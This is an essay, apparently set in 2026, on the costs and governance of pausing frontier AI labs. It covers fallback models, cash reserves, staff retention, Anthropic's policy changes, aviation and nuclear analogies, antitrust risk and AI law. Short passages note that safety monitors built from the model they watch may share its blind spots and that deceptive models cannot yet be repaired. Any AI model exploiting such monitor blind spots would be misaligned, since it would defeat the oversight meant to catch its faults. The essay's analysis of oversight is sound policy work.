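Having a fallback may also encourage executives to launch too early, because they think they can always switch back. This argument was stronger for NASA's objectors in 2006, because the space station could have sheltered the crew of a damaged shuttle. An older model can replace a faulty one for customers, but it can't recover stolen weights or undo a cyberattack, so it won't always count as a compensating measure on an override form.

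### Contracts and computers

A lab that has promised a customer a particular model for a year will find it hard to withdraw that model. The contract could instead promise a service and let the lab substitute a named older model if a pause rule requires it. Customers would need something in return, perhaps a refund for the loss of quality and a chance to test their products on the older model beforehand. They also have their own reason to want such a clause, because a model can become unavailable even if its maker has no pause rule. In June 2026, for example, the government made Anthropic suspend two models within hours.

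Contracts with suppliers are harder to change, since labs book computing power years ahead and pay for it whether or not they use it. But a lab can use the chips during a pause. It can run safety experiments from a list prepared in advance, or serve more customers if it is short of capacity, as OpenAI was in September. Some experiments will need the model that the lab has just paused, so they can run only where security is good enough.

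Renting some capacity for short periods would also help, because the lab could let those rentals lapse during a pause. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $54 million a day. Short-term capacity may well cost more per hour than long-term capacity.

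### Anthropic's promise to save for a pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training or delay a release, and promised that its partners would keep access to the models they already had. These promises amount to a cash reserve and a fallback model, and few companies have put either in a safety policy.

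The financial promise lost most of its purpose in February 2026, when Anthropic removed the commitment to pause that the money was meant to support. The company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic describes the public goals in its new safety roadmaps as "not hard commitments".

By then Anthropic was much richer than it had been in 2023. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the company's October filing to go public, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, or about $184 million a day, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026). If Anthropic had sold nothing for two weeks, it would have lost about $2.6 billion in revenue, equal to 2% of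 its cash.

A long pause would be harder to afford. An early November amendment to the October filing listed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments. If those payments fell evenly over ten years, which they probably won't, they would come to about $90 billion a year. Without revenue, the cash would cover them for less than 18 months, even before salaries.

A lab as rich as Anthropic can afford a short pause, but it may still be very reluctant to take one because cash can't do much about a falling share price. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the company's valuation depends on rapid growth, so investors would see a pause as a threat to the whole plan.

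A reserve is more useful to a smaller lab or one with a lot of debt. Such a lab could set aside enough money for 90 days of salaries and computing bills. Only a board committee should be able to release the money, and only for a pause. Without these restrictions, executives will probably spend it on something else.

### Paying for monitoring all year

Some preparation costs money even if the lab never pauses. The best public figure comes from OpenAI, whose new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. OpenAI runs lightweight detectors on the model's internal activity at every step and sends anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company would not pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI didn't disclose how much of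 its total computing it monitors, so the cost to the whole company is unknown.

If a lab spends $10 million a day running models and monitoring them adds 20%, the monitoring costs $2 million a day, or $730 million a year. That would pay for a 73-day pause costing $10 million a day. Monitoring is therefore an expensive way to make pauses cheaper, but it also catches problems before they cause harm.

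Monitoring can make a pause less disruptive by reducing how many runs have to stop. In July, OpenAI's monitoring was incomplete, and it had to clear its stopped jobs one at a time. A lab that monitors all its runs may be able to stop one and leave the rest going. This requires reliable monitoring, and a monitor built from the same model it watches may share that model's blind spots.

### Keeping researchers during a pause

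Researchers can leave during a pause and take their knowledge with them. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an online forum post, argues that a pause would most affect the staff who make models more capable. They tend to have high status in the company and would be valuable to a rival that hadn't paused. Executives who expect many of them to leave have a strong reason never to pause. Staff who stay might continue the forbidden work under another name.

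The post suggests warning staff when a pause looks likely in the next year, and offering paid leave to those who are unhappy. One commenter proposes giving every employee a "pause role", a project or team to join if work stops, which seems sensible for research staff in particular. Another notes that software companies often move people between teams, and that those who run servers or clean data could carry on much as before.

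Pay may matter more to staff than having interesting safety projects to work on during a pause. A researcher with $5 million in shares loses $250,000 if a pause lowers the share price by 5%, and an interesting project is hard pressed to make up for that. One suggestion is to pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value during a pause. Labs that can't afford this could at least make sure nobody loses a bonus because a pause delayed a launch.

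The post's author admitted to knowing almost nothing about how labs are run, and the argument predates OpenAI's pauses. Those pauses suggest that staff can also push a lab to pause, if Freedman was right that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers had it not paused. Another weakness of paid leave, raised in the discussion, is that it keeps experienced people away from rivals only until the rivals have trained others.

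### A two-week pause with and without a fallback

Suppose a lab about as big as Anthropic withdraws its newest model from sale for 14 days and stops training for the same period. The cost depends on several assumptions, all invented except the total revenue:

- The lab earns $184 million a day, of which the newest model brings in $110 million.
- Without a fallback, customers of the newest model spend nothing during the pause. With one, they spend three-quarters as much as usual.
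- Without a fallback, customers who account for 5% of the newest model's revenue leave for the following year. With one, the figure is 1%.
- The paused training costs $10 million a day in idle chips, and the lab finds no other use for them.
- Other bills stay the same.

| | Without a fallback | With a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost during the pause | $1,540 million | $385 million |
| Sales lost over the next year | $2,008 million | $402 million |
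| Idle chips | $140 million | $140 million |
| Total | $3,688 million | $927 million |

The fallback saves nearly $2.8 billion. If keeping it ready costs $1 million a day, it pays for itself as long as the lab has a pause like this at least once every seven and a half years. The number of customers who leave is the least certain assumption. If only 1% left without a fallback, the saving would fall to about $1.2 billion, and the lab would need a pause roughly every three years to justify the expense.

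Shared faults matter less here than they did for the spray trains, because a lab only needs its fallback to work most of the time, while a plant relies on its two trains almost never failing together. If one pause in ten also ruled out the older model, the average saving would fall by a tenth, to about $2.5 billion.

The fallback also changes when the lab should pause. If a disaster would cost $50 billion and a pause would remove the risk, the break-even chance of disaster is 7.4% without a fallback and 1.9% with one. An executive who puts the chance at 4% would therefore keep selling the model if the lab had no fallback, but withdraw it if the lab had one.

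A pause that only delays a launch is much cheaper, because the lab can fall back on the model it already sells. In this example the lab would lose $140 million on idle chips, plus whatever it would have earned by launching two weeks earlier.

### The lead that a spare cannot protect

These figures exclude the progress rivals make during the pause. In August, when OpenAI was slowing down and Anthropic was not, an analyst told Axios that the slowdown would "most likely propel" Anthropic to reach artificial general intelligence first. One analyst's guess is weak evidence, but people at the labs also seem to worry about falling behind. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a claim that it will lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and as a refusal to slow down alone.

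If a lab is three months ahead and its rivals keep working at the same pace, each two-week pause uses up about a sixth of its lead, so six or seven pauses would erase it. The lab could buy extra chips to make up the lost time, but rivals with similar budgets can buy them too, and they will have kept training during the pause.

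## Keeping the rule when competitors do not pause

If a lab pauses while its rivals keep training, a cash reserve can't make up for the lost weeks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, giving competition as its main reason. By the autumn, both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for rules that would slow every lab at once.

### Anthropic's case for not stopping alone

In its old policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. In version 3.0 of the policy, it argued that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. It wrote that if a careful lab stopped to build safeguards while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely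 enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had also lost faith in its original plan. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other labs to act too, but the evidence was rarely clear enough. In biology, for example, Anthropic said its models passed most of the quick tests. It could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish.

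The US government had become more interested in winning the AI race than in safety rules. Some of the safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to build. RAND describes the top level of its security scale, meant to stop attacks by the most capable governments, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It changed the promise openly instead, which was better. Under the old policy, though, a lab that couldn't build the safeguards in time was supposed to stop.

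### The escape clause and what replaced it

The old promise always had an exception. As GovAI recounts, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, dropped the emergency requirement and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

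Under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless. Under version 3.0, it begins with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay cover only those situations, and the one about rivals applies only if every rival has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. If five close rivals had excellent safeguards and a sixth did not, Anthropic would not have to delay, even if its own safeguards were worse than those of the five.

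Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and costs no more to build. But it doesn't promise to delay anything while it catches up.

### When a lone pause makes things worse

Suppose a careful lab's unfinished safeguards leave a 0.6% chance that its new model causes a disaster over the next three months, while a careless rival's model has a 2% chance of causing one. Pausing for those three months removes the careful lab's 0.6%, so the total risk goes up only if the pause raises the rival's risk above about 2.6%, an increase of nearly a third.

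A careful lab's pause might increase the risk from a rival if most of the lab's customers and several of its best researchers moved there. But a rival with nobody close behind it also has less reason to hurry, which might reduce the risk. Anthropic's policy gives no estimate of either effect.

The argument against pausing alone is probably weak for a pause of two weeks, which gives a rival little time to gain. It is much stronger for a pause of a year, after which the careful lab might no longer have a leading model to study or any influence over the others. A policy could treat these cases differently, for example by promising to pause alone for up to 30 days and making anything longer depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's policy doesn't make this distinction.

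Every lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use the same reasoning, so they could all carry on even though each believes the total risk is too high. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this dilemma in July, when many lab leaders thought a slowdown might soon be necessary but none felt able to slow down alone.

### What the critics said

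A promise to pause is only useful when a lab has a lot to lose by pausing, because otherwise it would pause anyway. A lab has the most to lose when rivals are close, and Anthropic's new promises mostly don't apply in that situation.

A pause that hurts the company can also persuade others that the danger is real. GovAI's reviewers thought a pause by Anthropic might have pushed governments and other companies to deal with the competition problem. If so, Anthropic gave up one of its better ways to address a problem it had complained about.

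OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a rough test of this. They drew a lot of attention, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman asked the UN Security Council in September for shared standards. But no other leading lab appears to have stopped because OpenAI did, and Anthropic explained in August why it didn't need to. The pauses may have helped the case for common rules, but they haven't yet produced any.

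GovAI also worried that other companies would copy the retreat. Eleven had adopted similar policies since 2023, many modelled on Anthropic's. OpenAI, at least, has not copied it. Its framework still contains a promise to halt, and the company has stopped work several times since February.

GovAI's overall verdict was mixed. Its reviewers disliked the change at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, so they preferred the new policy as more honest. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models used only inside the company. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. They argued that if competition was the real obstacle, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

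This argument is mostly persuasive, but it may undervalue a promise that a company would probably break. Breaking the promise in public would have embarrassed Anthropic, and wanting to avoid that might have made it prepare its safeguards earlier. Anthropic credits the old policy with forcing it to build better filters.

Criticism of Anthropic grew louder as the company prepared to sell shares. On November 18, 2026, the day before its stock began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited its decision to drop the pause commitment. By November 24 the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers ranged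 from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. The number of signatures shows how much trust the company has lost, but it doesn't show whether the company's reasoning about rivals is wrong.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the general strategy that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. The decision to stop would therefore depend on the company's own beliefs, with no stated condition that would trigger it.

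### Repair orders that bind every airline

Aviation regulators have a way to stop careful airlines from losing business to careless ones. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legal order to inspect, repair or stop flying the affected aircraft. An airline breaks the law each time it flies an aircraft that doesn't comply.

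After Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed in 2000, the FAA ordered every American operator of the MD-80 and related models to inspect the jackscrew, in many cases within 72 hours. A later directive required operators to grease it every 650 flight hours, about a quarter of the interval Alaska had been using. An airline that wanted to grease more often no longer had to worry that its rivals were saving money by greasing less.

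A directive can also specify who decides when flying resumes. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9. The next day, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type. On January 24, it approved an inspection procedure, and airlines could return each aircraft to service once it had passed inspection.

A directive removes the competitive disadvantage of grounding planes only among airlines that fly the same type of aircraft. Alaska and United were the only American airlines that flew the MAX 9, so when it was grounded, the others kept their fleets in service and probably picked up some of the stranded passengers. Boeing later paid Alaska about $160 million in compensation.

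The idea is harder to apply to AI because each lab builds its own models, so a fault in Astra doesn't prove that Claude has the same fault. But labs share some software, training methods and network designs. After a model reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS server in September, a regulator could have ordered every lab to check its own servers within 72 hours. It could also have ordered labs to patch the flaw OpenAI found in Brotli, the compression tool.

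FAA directives work because the agency can legally ground an aircraft and engineers usually know how to fix it. No American regulator has comparable power over AI training, and nobody knows how to repair a deceptive model. Directives would therefore suit security faults at labs much better than misalignment.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant 18 months earlier, without serious damage, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

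By the end of that year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and spread such lessons. Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other utilities visits each plant and grades it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO does not publish the grades but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face people who could suffer for its mistakes. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

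The utilities accepted this largely because they feared that another meltdown anywhere would turn the public against all of them. They also had local monopolies at the time, so a utility in Ohio could tell one in Georgia how to run a reactor better without losing customers.

Peer pressure had limits even then. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC found that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant. It took that shutdown to make the owner act. INPO then pressed the owner's directors to change its leadership, and its top executives left the following year. INPO's inspections also didn't prevent the hole in the lid at Davis-Besse.

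Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after INPO began, but the NRC also tightened its rules in that period, so it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed.

The oil industry tried to copy INPO after Deepwater Horizon. A presidential commission recommended a similar body in 2011, but warned that oil companies compete and guard their technology closely. The commission also thought the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, was poorly suited to host one, but the companies set up a Center for Offshore Safety there anyway.

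AI labs are more like oil companies than the utilities of 1979, since they compete directly and have valuable secrets. Still, what happens to one lab affects the others to some extent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) urged every leading lab to behave as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it, because similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry. But labs lack a regulator like the NRC, and an insurer would struggle to set premiums without knowing how often models cause serious harm.

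### Asking for limits on everyone

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted governments to be able to slow development if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

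By September, executives were also urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That month Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and by November it had begun working with outside evaluators. A White House accord backed similar steps across the industry.

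Amodei meant a slower pace, not a halt to training. He hoped this would give researchers an extra year or two to improve alignment before models reached critical levels of ability.

The evaluators could also check whether a lab was keeping a promise to slow down. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf objected, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. Peach Bottom supports his objection. Karpf also pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

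Amodei's November essay outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of the most advanced development more generally. Such a law could bind a lab that refused to join a voluntary scheme.

### Why labs can't simply agree to pause

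American antitrust law makes it risky for labs to agree among themselves to pause. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few types automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could look like one of these, because competing companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

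The risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a failed test at one lab would also stop work on similar models at the others. Felstead compares several versions:

- If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the labs have a better defence. But one lab's failed test still keeps another lab's product off the market.
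- If the labs sign a formal agreement with one another, the risk is highest.

For a pause to hold, labs would need firm commitments, a way to check compliance and consequences for cheating, but a prosecutor could use all of these as evidence of an illegal agreement.

The labs could argue that they were protecting the public, but this might not help. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering would be dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause meant to prevent a catastrophe. Even so, a lab's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to. An earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*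 (Felstead, 2025), argued that fear of such lawsuits can also discourage labs from testing models together or sharing safety information.

New guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the antitrust uncertainty. A law that required labs to stop at set thresholds would remove most of it, because labs that stop to obey a law are not conspiring. In the meantime, a lab can still adopt a default pause on its own and publish the standard it uses.

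### How to measure a shared limit

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

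OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10, and if that probability improves to 1 in 8, its perplexity falls to 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a shared limit would be a perplexity that labs agreed not to go below until their safeguards were ready.

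The amount of computing used is easier to count than perplexity, but a limit on it would become looser over time even if nobody changed it. Labs keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred perplexity for this reason, but was unsure that it was the right measure for pacing.

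Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, though labs rarely share theirs, and offered to work on common measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He also pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

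A limit based only on perplexity has a serious gap. Developers measure perplexity after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and teaches the model skills such as writing code and solving problems. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity and very different hacking abilities. OpenAI's two-week pause in August applied to reinforcement learning, so a perplexity limit would not have required it.

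A shared limit would therefore also need direct tests of dangerous abilities. Constantin observed that OpenAI's proposal also left out where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, and what would happen to a lab that didn't. A lab that suspected a rival of cheating would still have the same reason to go on.

### What the law can stop

Some governments already have rules for advanced AI, but most of them leave the decision to pause with the company.

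| Rule | Who can stop the work | Who can let it resume |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The company, using its own criteria for acceptable risk | The company, after a new risk assessment |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, for models on sale in the EU | The Commission, if it imposed the restriction |
| California's SB 53 | The company | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The company | The company |
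| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department |

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a default pause. Companies that sign it promise to go on developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If they haven't, they must add safeguards and assess the risks again, and withhold or withdraw the model if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, so Anthropic still has a promise of this kind in Europe. But each company defines acceptable risk for itself, and signing is voluntary, so Meta was able to refuse.

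The AI Act is binding. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model, and to fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue if it refuses. These powers apply to the European market, and it's unclear whether the Commission could use them to stop a training run in California.

A fine of that size could change a lab's decision. A lab that took in as much every quarter as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026 would have annual revenue of about $68 billion and face a maximum fine of about $2 billion. In the earlier example, a two-week pause cost a similar lab $927 million with a fallback model and $3.7 billion without one. With a fallback, pausing would be cheaper than refusing even if the lab expected only a 50% chance of the full fine. Without one, refusing to pause and paying the fine would be cheaper.

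California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The state can't order a pause, but a lab that put a default pause in its framework would break the law by ignoring it. This protection is limited because the lab can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The invented lab whose pauses cost $10 million a day would lose more than that by pausing for two and a half hours. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so SB 53 doesn't automatically enforce everything in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

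New York's legislature at first went further than California, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law, though New York's act gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei conceded that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough. The federal government used a much stronger power against his company that same month.

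On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on July 1. The decisions to stop and to resume were not Anthropic's. The order applied only to Anthropic, although OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An executive order that month had described a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In October, an analysis in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. By contrast, airlines with a grounded MAX 9 could read the inspection procedure for returning it to service.
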